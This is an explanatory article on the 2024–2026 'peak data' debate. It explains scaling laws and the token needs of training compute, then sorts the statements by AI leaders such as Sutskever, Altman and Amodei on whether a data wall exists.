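# "Peak data" and the dispute among AI leaders over a data wall, 2024 to 2026

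## How language models are trained on text, and why more computing calls for more data

"Peak data" and "data wall" both refer to a supposed limit on artificial intelligence. Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, the supply is finite, and by some accounts developers have already used most of it. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start the laboratory Safe Superintelligence, told the NeurIPS research conference that AI had reached peak data. In January 2025 Elon Musk said that AI training had exhausted human knowledge. Other heads of AI companies disagreed. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from late 2024, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying "There is no wall." It also quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who saw no evidence that progress was levelling off but acknowledged that it could stop at any time.

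The dispute rests on the assumption that more computing calls for more text. As recently as 2021, the leading laboratories trained their models as though more computing called for hardly any more text. They later changed their minds, for reasons that take a little arithmetic to explain.

### Tokens and the stages of training

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so a trillion tokens are about 750 billion words, or 7.5 million novels of 100,000 words each.

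The function's output depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A modern model has billions of them, and pretraining is the first and broadest stage of setting them. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of web pages, books and computer code. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program checks which token actually comes next and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that token's probability. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token serves as the correct answer. The loss measures the model's error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15 per cent.

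Later stages of training turn this text predictor into something people can use. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the research institute Epoch AI. It then used supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it according to a score for the result. The rules below apply only to pretraining.

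### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss (its prediction error) from its size, measured in parameters, and the amount of training text, measured in tokens. The relation is a power law, which means that each time a developer multiplies the parameters or the tokens by ten, the part of the error that comes from having too few of them shrinks by the same fraction. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential version in 2020. They advised a developer with ten times the compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, counted in FLOP) to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. With data needs growing that slowly, a shortage of text would have been a distant concern. The field followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had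 280 billion, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned the advice. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one experiment, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, so larger models were trained on fewer tokens. At each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked the capacity to make full use of their text and larger ones were trained on too little of it. The best model size and the best number of tokens both grew roughly with the square root of the compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference from Kaplan's results partly to method, since Kaplan's group had used the same learning-rate schedule for training runs of every length and had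 worked mostly with very small models.

They then tested the prediction at full scale. Their model Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and over four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a collection of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60 per cent. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens to each parameter became the rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, which balances model size and text to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute.

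The formula itself has three parts, with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can foresee every next word. The second term is the added loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the added loss from limited training text. The published values, which were slightly wrong, were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the paper and found that the published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted Chinchilla's design. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit is E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which brings the ratio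 back to about 20.

### From compute to tokens

Two working rules are enough to turn a compute budget into a demand for text. Training costs about six operations per parameter per token (two to make the prediction, four to work out and apply the correction), so C ≈ 6ND. And compute-optimal training uses D ≈ 20N. Putting N = D/20 into the first rule gives C ≈ 6D²/20, and therefore

D ≈ √(20C/6).

The number of tokens needed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute calls for twice the tokens, and a hundred times the compute calls for ten times as many.

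A common outside estimate of the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For that budget, the rule gives √(20 × 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 6) ≈ 8.2 × 10¹², or about 8 trillion tokens, for a model of about 410 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues projected 5.9 trillion tokens for half that budget and 11 trillion for 1.7 times that budget. OpenAI has not published the figures it actually used.

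A training run a hundred times larger would need 82 trillion tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, where a compute-optimal model would need some 400 trillion tokens, the paper's central estimate of all the usable public text on the indexed web. The paper also found that language-model datasets grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year between 2010 and 2024, while Our World in Data puts the factor at three. The amount of text people write grows far more slowly than either estimate.

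### What happens when the text stops growing

If a developer has 8.2 trillion tokens, can get no more, and keeps spending on larger models, the second term in the formula shrinks towards zero. The third term, the penalty for finite text, stays the same, so the loss cannot fall below E plus that term. The table uses the corrected fit to show the loss above E, first with the text held fixed and then with parameters and tokens growing by equal factors.

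| Training compute (FLOP) | Text held at 8.2 trillion tokens | Text grows with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| 2 × 10²⁷ | 0.048 | 0.037 |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 0.041 | 0.016 |

If the amount of text is fixed, no model can get below 0.039, however large it is. A developer who can find ten times as much text can get below that figure with a hundred times the compute. The two columns hardly differ for the first tenfold increase in compute, so the effects of a text shortage would appear gradually. The formula also contains no wall, since the loss keeps falling in both columns, though each further improvement takes more compute.

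The decimals are not very reliable. The training runs used to fit the formula reached about 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of where the table begins, and a change in loss corresponds only loosely to a change in what a model can do. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained every model on less than one full pass through their data, so the formula doesn't account for using the same text several times.

A revision from August 2026 keeps the floor and makes the shortage somewhat worse. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, working at Meta, noticed that the older formula goes wrong where a model has far too much or too little text for its size. Its two penalties simply add up, which implies that an extra parameter is worth the same whether the model sees much text or little. They measured this directly on a public set of 404 training runs and found that it was false: more text makes added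 parameters more valuable, and the reverse. Their formula raises the sum of the two penalties to a power k,

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E,

which gives back the old one when k = 1. On their two main sets of runs k came out between 0.31 and 0.45. If N grows without limit, (B/D^β)^k + E remains, so the floor is still there, and on the way down to it a developer short of text gets less out of each enlargement of the model. On the original Chinchilla measurements, however, k was about 0.77 and the new formula predicted little better than the old.

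### Why developers depart from twenty to one

Later research has mostly supported the figure of 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the model sizes in the original paper could be interpreted in three ways, differing by up to 15 per cent, and that the ratio stayed near 20 under all three. The ratio can be lower on newer datasets. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two of them, with no trend as compute grew. The amount of data needed varies with the square root of the ratio, so halving the ratio to 10 reduces the data needed for a budget of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP only from 8.2 trillion tokens to 5.8 trillion.

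Estimates disagree more for very large budgets. Videau and colleagues extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the public runs, the largest of which in the main set used about one five-thousandth of that compute. The old formula, fitted to those runs, gave about 380 tokens per parameter (36 trillion tokens in all), while the new one gave 20 to 40 (8 to 12 trillion). They also found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell slowly as compute rose, so a hundredfold budget would need about seven times the text, rather than the ten times given by the square-root rule. On Meta's own runs, the ratio rose with compute. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), using the same public runs as Videau and colleagues, found that the square-root rule held. These estimates are too uncertain to give a frontier model's token needs to two digits, but no recent result supports a return to Kaplan's advice of adding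 mostly parameters.

In practice, developers deliberately train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. The rule minimises loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, which grows with the model's size. A company that expects billions of queries does better to overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more tokens than is compute-optimal. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). By the rule, the same training compute should have gone into a model of some 77 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth as much text. That model would have had a lower loss but cost nearly ten times as much per answer. Meta's largest model of that generation, with 405 billion parameters, stayed much closer to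 the rule, at 39 tokens per parameter in Epoch AI's table.

The case for overtraining gets stronger when a model makes many attempts at each problem. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) included the compute used for those attempts in the total budget and tested the result on 106 small models. With equal compute for training and equal compute for answering, an overtrained model of 37 million parameters could make about 27 attempts, while a compute-optimal one of 455 million could make two. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the small model was right at least once in 49.9 per cent of cases and the large one in 27.3 per cent. Counting a success when any attempt is right favours the small model, since a user would still have to pick out the correct answer. The models tested also all had fewer than a billion parameters. Even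 so, the advantage found for overtraining is consistent with what companies do in practice.

Sparse models also raise the demand for text. A sparse or "mixture-of-experts" model divides much of itself into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 22 per parameter overall, or 400 per parameter in use. Compute depends on the parameters in use. For DeepSeek-V3's budget of 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the rule for ordinary models gives only 3.4 trillion tokens.

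DeepSeek's choice fits the research. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) found that, for the same compute, a model with more experts should have fewer active parameters and train on more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) likewise found that greater sparsity lowered both the best number of active parameters and the achievable loss at every budget tried. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) concludes that text and active parameters should still grow together, and that extra experts mainly change the constants in the scaling law. That would mean the best amount of text still grows with the square root of compute, but with a larger constant.

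Adding experts to a model is a poor substitute for adding training text, at least for some tasks. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that accuracy on memory tasks kept rising as models gained parameters relative to their training tokens, but accuracy on reasoning tasks peaked near 20 tokens per total parameter and fell as that ratio dropped further.

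## What people mean by a data wall, and what was denied in November 2024

Under scaling laws, a shortage of text should have a gradual effect, making models slightly worse than they would otherwise have been, but the public dispute started suddenly. Within five days in November 2024, reporters at The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg wrote that the newest models were improving less than their makers had hoped. All of them mentioned a shortage of data as one of several causes. The heads of several AI companies then denied that there was a wall, mostly without mentioning data.

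### The three reports

On Saturday 9 November, The Information published a story by Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati about Orion, the large model that OpenAI was preparing to follow GPT-4. Casey Newton reprinted the main passages in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*. Altman had told staff in May that Orion would probably be significantly better than the previous flagship. Employees who had tried it agreed that it beat earlier models, but said the gain was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One employee thought it was better with language but possibly no better at writing code. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* adds, citing anonymous staff, that Orion had matched GPT-4 after only a quarter of its training, so the rest had improved it less than OpenAI hoped.

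OpenAI employees and researchers did give "a dwindling supply of high-quality text" as one reason for the slowdown, in a passage reproduced by Marketing AI Institute. They said developers had largely extracted what they could from websites, books and other public sources. *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (Sparks, 2024) reports that OpenAI had also formed an internal task force to work out how to proceed as training data dwindled.

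Reuters followed on 11 November, this time with a named source. Ilya Sutskever told Hu and Tong (2024), in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, that the results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He gave no figures and said only that his company was working on an alternative. Three anonymous sources described delays and disappointing results at the major laboratories as they tried to outdo GPT-4. Hu and Tong also wrote, without citing a source, that AI models had exhausted all the easily accessible data in the world. In the same passage they blamed electricity shortages and hardware failures, which are more likely when hundreds of chips run together for months. Sutskever's remarks in the article did not mention data, but he raised the subject a month later at NeurIPS.

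Bloomberg's story of 13 November, which NDTV republished in full, covered three companies. Two people said that Orion had missed OpenAI's targets and had done badly in late summer on coding questions it had not been trained on. Two people traced its weak coding partly to a lack of code to train on. Orion was still in post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Three people said that the next version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Two people described trouble at Anthropic with Claude 3.5 Opus, and one of them said that the model improved on its predecessor less than it should have, given its size and cost. The reporters added, without citing a source, that untapped, high-quality human-made data was getting harder to find, and they treated the cost of the new models as an equally serious problem.

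The agreement among the three accounts is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Bloomberg had two or three informants for each company and some of them may also have spoken to the other outlets. The standard of comparison was also poor. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, pointed out in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) that GPT-4 had used roughly a hundred times the compute of GPT-3. OpenAI had not published Orion's compute, and if the increase from GPT-4 was smaller, a scaling law would predict a smaller gain. Sevilla had also talked to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought their hopes were extremely high. Some had expected a model that could already write a doctoral thesis.

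The reporters' claims about data varied greatly in strength. Bloomberg reported that new sources of data were harder to find. The Information reported that developers had used most of the public data, and Hu and Tong wrote that all the easily accessible data had been used up. Only The Information gave a source for its claim, attributing it to informants.

### Four claims under one name

The word "wall" predates the worry about data. In March 2022, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus published an essay arguing that deep learning was hitting a wall. As he recalls in *CONFIRMED*, he argued that making models larger would not stop them from inventing facts or teach them abstraction. That criticism is about the method and would apply even if the supply of text were endless. Altman and others mocked him for it. Marcus notes in Fortune (2025) that Elon Musk was still sharing a meme against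 the idea in June 2024, seven months before Musk said that AI training had exhausted human knowledge.

By late 2024 writers were using the word for several things. The Economist's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang dismisses fears that AI has hit a wall* defined it as a limit to the forces that had improved AI for fifteen years. To the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, the "data wall" was a speed bump: text on the internet was growing, but more slowly than compute. Sparks ran everything together, moving from scarce text to disappointing models to the possible end of an era of rapid growth. Four claims need separating:

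- The exhaustion claim is that developers have already trained on all the usable human text, or soon will have.
- The constraint claim is that data, rather than compute or money, is what now limits pretraining.
- The returns claim is that larger pretraining runs bring smaller improvements than developers expected.
- The halt claim is that AI progress as a whole will stop or slow sharply as a result.

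People tend to read these as a chain, in which each claim brings the next one with it. None of the links is secure.

Take a developer who has trained on every usable token it can find, 8.2 trillion of them, and whose chips can supply 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The exhaustion claim is true of this developer. But 8.2 trillion tokens is the compute-optimal amount for that budget, so more text would do nothing to lower the loss, while more chips would. If the developer then gets ten times the compute and no new text, the corrected Chinchilla formula still gives it about 85 per cent of the improvement it would have had with text to match. The constraint claim is false of it for now. It can also be true where the exhaustion claim is false. On SemiAnalysis's account plenty of new text keeps appearing, and training runs simply outgrow it. (SemiAnalysis took this to be why the very largest models had seen few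 tokens for their size. Meta's biggest Llama 3 model, smaller than those but trained on 39 tokens per parameter, does not fit the pattern.)

If the same developer had a hundred times its original compute but no new text, the formula puts its loss at 0.048 above the unavoidable minimum, compared with 0.037 if it had enough text. Data is limiting the run, but anyone who had put the fixed 8.2 trillion tokens into the formula beforehand would have forecast 0.048. The constraint claim would therefore be true and the returns claim false, because the returns claim is about results falling short of expectations. A run can also disappoint its developers when they have all the text they need, if the hardware fails or their expectations were too high.

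Alexandr Wang, then head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, distinguished a wall in pretraining from a wall in AI progress at a San Francisco conference on 20 November, covered in Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*. He said that pretraining on huge amounts of internet data had "genuinely hit a wall", but that progress in AI had not. OpenAI's o1, released in preview two months earlier, was an example of progress outside pretraining. It works through a problem at length before answering, and so gets better results from compute spent after training. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, similarly argues that pretraining is only one part of developing a model and can level off while the other parts keep improving.

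Of the four claims, the constraint claim had the least support in November 2024. Hu and Tong named chips and electricity as well as data, and Bloomberg's reporters named cost. Ali Ghodsi of the software company Databricks told the same San Francisco audience that cost alone made ever-bigger models impractical, whether or not there was a wall. On Sevilla's figures, a developer would have run short of chips well before it ran short of text. He told Booth that a model a hundred times the scale of GPT-4 would need up to a million chips. The largest cluster of its kind, Musk's in Memphis, had 100,000. By the square-root rule, training such a model would take about 82 trillion tokens, a fifth of the central estimate for usable public text on the indexed web.

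That holds for text in general, but perhaps not for particular kinds. Ege Erdil, also of Epoch AI, told Booth that the shortage was acute in reasoning and mathematics, where little high-quality material exists. The informants who blamed Orion's coding problems on a lack of code were also describing a shortage of one kind of data. Erdil did not conclude that progress would slow. He said each tenfold increase in scale had always needed its own innovations, and he expected the same of this one.

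### Denials of the returns claim

The plainest contradiction came from Anthropic, whose spokesperson told Booth that the company had not seen "any signs of deviations from scaling laws". Sparks reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, saw "no sign" that scaling had begun to fail. An OpenAI employee who posts as Adam.GPT wrote on 10 November that the traditional scaling laws, about training larger models for longer, were still very much in force. On 20 November, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used in training, dismissed the fear of a wall, which The Economist had defined as a limit to scaling laws.

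Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, often appears in lists of those who denied the wall. Marcus dates Scott's best-known defence of scaling to May 2024, six months before the first reports on Orion. Scott's talk contradicted the claim about returns, but it came too early to be evidence of what the companies later found.

Anthropic's statement and Bloomberg's account of Claude 3.5 Opus could both be accurate, although they seem to conflict. Scaling laws predict loss, whereas Bloomberg's source was talking about evaluations, which test what a model can do. A model can match the predicted loss exactly and still score lower on evaluations than hoped.

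Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, more or less conceded this in December, in a passage that Willison (2024) reposted on the 23rd. Clark wrote that talk of scaling hitting a wall was true "in a very narrow sense", because larger models had been gaining less than their predecessors did on challenging benchmarks. This narrow sense did not concern data. He thought the talk was false in a larger sense, because techniques like those behind o3, the successor to o1, meant that scaling was continuing and perhaps speeding up, if one counted the compute a model uses when it answers. So Clark granted the returns claim, at least as measured by benchmarks, and denied the halt claim.

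Some observers thought that even the claim of diminishing returns had been accepted too quickly. The essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* says industry opinion had swung to the view that model scaling was over and longer reasoning was the way forward, but it calls declaring model scaling dead premature.

### Denials of the halt claim

Dario Amodei's statements that month varied in confidence. In a podcast with Lex Fridman, released on 11 November, he said he would bet on scaling laws continuing but was not certain they would. He called them empirical regularities and included "we could run out of data" among the things that might derail progress. He also said that people had raised objections at every stage of scaling, that running out of data was one of the latest, and that he had seen this happen often enough to think scaling would probably continue. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*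 quotes, without a date, his remark that nothing was levelling off. He hedged that remark too, saying that he wonders with each new model whether it will be the one that is no better.

At the San Francisco conference, Amodei was firmer, saying that nothing he had seen led him to expect a slowdown and that he did not think there was "any barrier". Earlier that day, Wang had told the same audience that pretraining had hit a wall. Newcomer presents Amodei as correcting Wang, but the two men agreed about progress as a whole. Amodei has kept to this position. According to The Decoder, he has since told the Financial Times that he sees nothing slowing down.

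In India in October, Huang had already given a reason not to fear a halt. He spoke of "a second scaling law", which applies when a model is answering, and said it was adding to demand for Nvidia's newest chips. If he was right, progress could continue even if larger pretraining runs brought little improvement, so his argument does not address whether returns from pretraining were shrinking.

Microsoft is OpenAI's largest backer, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was hardly one of the deniers. At Microsoft's annual conference on 19 November, he said that there was a lot of debate about whether the industry had "hit the wall with scaling laws". Marcus took this as a concession. New Savanna's *Gary Marcus vindicated on the limits of scaling?* (2024) reports that he responded with a post on the three stages through which a scientific truth passes, from ridicule to general acceptance, and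 cited Nadella as evidence of the last.

### "There is no wall"

Altman's post is the hardest of the denials to interpret. He published only those four words, on 14 November, the day after Bloomberg's story. OpenAI had declined to comment to Reuters and Bloomberg, so there was no fuller statement to clarify what he meant.

Readers took Altman's statement in at least three ways. O'Toole (2024), in *AI Quotation of the Year*, read it as a belief that AI would keep advancing to superhuman ability and beyond, and so as a denial of the halt claim. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says 'there is no wall'* (2024) likewise took it as an apparent answer to fears of a slowdown. Three months later, Marcus, in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, read it as a denial that pure scaling would run out, and so as a denial of the returns claim. Windows Central connected it with a "knowledge cap",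 a limit set by the supply of training data, but acknowledged that Altman had not categorically addressed that limit.

Booth reports that Altman was responding to a post in which Marcus said that events had proved him right about diminishing returns. Altman was therefore probably denying the wall Marcus described, which never depended on a shortage of data. But Marcus believed both that bigger models were bringing smaller gains and that the field as a whole was stuck. Someone could reject only the second claim and still say there is no wall, so knowing that Altman was answering Marcus does not settle which claim he meant.

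His other statements suggest that the post was denying a halt in progress. On 31 October, when a Reddit user asked him about GPT-5, he replied that OpenAI was prioritising o1 and its successors, and that limited computing made it hard to release many things in parallel. Efrati, in a follow-up for The Information, connected that answer with the slowing improvement of the GPT models. If OpenAI was moving its effort to reasoning models, it could accept everything its employees had said about Orion and still expect rapid progress. Newton, in Platformer, also read the post as denying what the reports implied more than what they alleged.

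Three weeks later, on 4 December, Altman repeated his denial at the New York Times's DealBook Summit. According to a summary in Video Highlight's *The Next Frontier*, he said that nothing stood in the way of progress, named compute, data and algorithms as the inputs to scaling, and described synthetic data, which models generate, as a way to get more data. Sundar Pichai of Google also rejected the idea of a wall that day. But Marketing AI Institute reports that he expected further advances to need technical breakthroughs, so he was not claiming that larger models would be enough.

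Altman most likely used the four words to deny the halt claim, the only reading under which he was not contradicting his own staff. He may also have meant to deny the returns claim, as his employee Adam.GPT had done four days before. Very little suggests he meant that there was plenty of human text left.

### How many of them denied that the text had run out

The table sets the denials beside the claim that each one most plausibly addresses.

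| Speaker | Date | Words or substance | Claim addressed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Scott, Microsoft | May 2024 | Defended scaling in a talk | Returns, before the reports | Fortune |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | October 2024 | "a second scaling law" | Halt | Hu and Tong |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 11 November | Scaling will "probably" continue | Returns and halt; grants that data could run out | Booth; NDTV |
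| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 14 November | "there is no wall" | Halt, perhaps also returns | O'Toole |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 19 November | Asked whether scaling laws had hit a wall | None denied | The Economist |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 20 November | Dismissed fears of a wall | Returns | The Economist |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 20 November | Did not see "any barrier" | Halt | Newcomer |
| Anthropic spokesperson | By 21 November | No "deviations from scaling laws" | Returns | Booth |
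| Eric Schmidt, formerly Google | By 26 November | "no sign" of scaling failing | Returns | Sparks |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 4 December | No barriers; synthetic data adds to supply | Halt, and in part constraint | Video Highlight |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | By 23 December | True "in a very narrow sense" | Grants returns, denies halt | Willison |

None of these statements contradicts the exhaustion claim. Only two of the speakers mentioned the supply of data. Amodei said that it might run out and that he expected the industry to find a way around the problem if it did. Judging by the DealBook summary, Altman treated data as something a company can make. Both positions could be true even if developers had already used every worthwhile page on the web, and a laboratory that believed it had done so would have more reason to make synthetic data.

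The denials do assume that the training text will keep growing, from some source, because pretraining could not otherwise keep improving at the old rate. Schmidt and the Anthropic spokesperson were committed to this, whether or not they had it in mind, but their position did not require the new text to be human writing. When Sutskever told NeurIPS in December that the supply of data had peaked, he was claiming something that nobody in the table had denied.

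## The claims that data had peaked or been used up

Sutskever announced "peak data" in Vancouver on Friday 13 December 2024, while accepting an award for a paper he wrote with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. It was one of two papers from the 2014 conference honoured for their influence since, as reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024). In his talk, he reviewed his slides from 2014 and said which ideas had lasted and which had not. The concluding slide had claimed that a very big neural network trained on a very big dataset was bound to succeed. He thought that, on a charitable reading, this had proved right. He then argued that the supply of data had stopped growing.

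### The argument at NeurIPS

A transcript on the Chinese programming site CSDN, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲* ("Ilya's latest talk at NeurIPS 2024"), covers the whole speech. The argument about pretraining takes up about a minute of it and has four steps:

1. Compute keeps growing, because hardware and algorithms improve and clusters of chips get larger.
2. Data does not grow, because "we have but one internet".
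3. Pretraining makes progress by training larger networks on larger datasets.
4. So "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end".

Sutskever did not state the third step, but he had just credited all the progress of recent years to extremely large networks trained on huge datasets. He had also said that today's best learning algorithms need as many data points as they have parameters. His figure was too low by the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, but by either figure a larger model needs more text.

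The second step is false if taken literally, since people add to the one internet every day. But the argument still works if usable text grows more slowly than developers' need for it. Suppose a developer has 8.2 trillion tokens, the compute-optimal amount for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its compute grows fourfold every year, and the text it can get grows by 10 per cent. After three years it has 64 times the compute and, by the square-root rule, could use eight times the text, or about 66 trillion tokens, but it would have only about 11 trillion. A faster-growing web would delay the shortage, but the supply of text would have to double every year to prevent it.

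Sutskever predicted the end only of pretraining "as we know it", meaning the practice of enlarging the model and the dataset together and getting a predictable improvement each time. Developers could go on pretraining for as long as they were willing to pay, because under the scaling laws a larger model trained on the same text still improves a little. He did not say when the current practice would end. The date depends on how much text exists and how much of it developers have already used, and he gave no figure for either.

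Right after announcing the peak, Sutskever added a qualification that most reports left out. He said that the field would have to deal with the data it had, and that this would still "let us go quite far". The qualification is missing from the Reuters story, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (Dastin, 2024), from The Decoder's account, and from Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. The exception was The Verge's *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever says the way AI is built is about to change*, which reported his belief that existing data could still take AI further, consistent with the transcript. But the quotation in that story, as reposted in Digitpatrox's *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever predicts the end of AI pre-training*, skips from "the data that we have" to "There's only one internet" and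 omits the hopeful words in between.

Sutskever then listed what might come after pretraining: agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps with some independence), synthetic data and inference-time compute. He presented these as other people's speculations. He called all three "very good things to do" but was fairly unenthusiastic about the first two. He was sure that something would eventually come of agents, and he said that working out what synthetic data means was a big challenge. He cited OpenAI's o1 as a working example of inference-time compute.

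He based his optimism on an example from biology, a graph of brain mass against body mass. Most mammals, including the non-human primates, fall along one line, while hominids, the close relatives of modern humans, fall along another with a different slope. He took this as a precedent because it showed that evolution had found a second way to scale brains. AI researchers had so far scaled only the first thing they had worked out how to, and he had no doubt that they would find another. He ended by predicting superintelligent systems that reason, act on their own and understand things from limited data, though he declined to say how or when.

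Sutskever, whose phrase "peak data" became the best-known slogan for the data wall, rejected the halt claim as firmly as Altman had a month earlier. He came closest to asserting the constraint claim, in the form of a forecast that if compute grows and data does not, data will eventually limit pretraining.

### What had peaked

"Peak data" recalls "peak oil", and Sutskever made the comparison when he called data "the fossil fuel of AI". The phrase could mean that text production has passed its highest point, that the stock of text has stopped growing, or that developers have used the stock up, and each would put developers in a very different situation.

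In the oil industry, a peak is the year of highest production. Production continues afterward but falls each year, and a great deal of oil may still be underground. Sutskever did not suggest that text had peaked in this sense, which would mean that people now write less each year than they used to. As far as anyone can tell, they write more.

A stock of data that has stopped growing is more like a library that no longer buys books. Readers can still use everything in it, and a good reader may get more out of it than a poor one did. This reading fits Sutskever's premises. "We have but one internet" and "there'll be no more" both describe a collection of fixed size, and his remark about going quite far with existing data makes sense only if that data is still useful.

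The corrected Chinchilla formula suggests that, with text held at 8.2 trillion tokens, extra compute alone could still remove up to about half of the loss above the unavoidable minimum. Repeated passes over the text or better methods might remove more.

The comparison with fossil fuels is misleading here because training on text does not use it up. Other companies can train on the same text, and the same company can train on it again, though the model may learn less from a second pass. The Decoder pointed out that people can copy files but not oil. Its reporter suggested that Sutskever was probably thinking of the knowledge in the text, which copying does not increase. That is plausible, but it concerns how much a model can learn from the text, and his premises are only about how much text there is.

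The comparison with fossil fuels works better for rates. Coal and oil took millions of years to form, and people are burning them within a few centuries. Most of the web took about thirty years to write, while the datasets developers drew from it grew about 2.4-fold a year. In both cases, use has grown much faster than the supply can. This is a good reason to expect a shortage, even if nothing has run out yet.

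Some journalists missed the difference between a stock of data that would not grow and one that had been used up. Computing quoted Sutskever as telling the audience that "now we've run out". According to the CSDN transcript, he said "we've achieved peak data and there'll be no more". A separate transcription, CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, differs only in using "hit" instead of "achieved".

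### Sutskever before and after the talk

Sutskever had already discussed running out of data in March 2023, when he was still chief scientist of OpenAI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether the internet had enough tokens to teach models to reason. Sutskever answered about tokens in general. He thought they would run out one day, and that by then developers would need ways of improving models without more data. For now, he said, the situation was "still quite good" and there was "still lots to go". He said text alone could take the field very far, and that adding other kinds of data, such as images, looked fruitful. When Patel asked where the uncollected tokens were, Sutskever said he obviously could not answer that for OpenAI.

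A month later, in Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023), he gave a reason unrelated to data for expecting the pace of progress to change. He said that scaling had brought much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-3, but that large training runs now needed more time and infrastructure. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, again without mentioning data. Before the NeurIPS talk, he had given at least two reasons why pretraining might slow down, and only one was a shortage of text.

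In his second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Sutskever again described the shortage as still to come. He said pretraining "will run out of data" at some point because the data is "very clearly finite". He added that Google's Gemini team seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining, though he based this on what people were posting on Twitter. Once the data did run out, he said, developers could look for a different pretraining recipe, turn to reinforcement learning or try something else. He described the situation as a return to an age of research.

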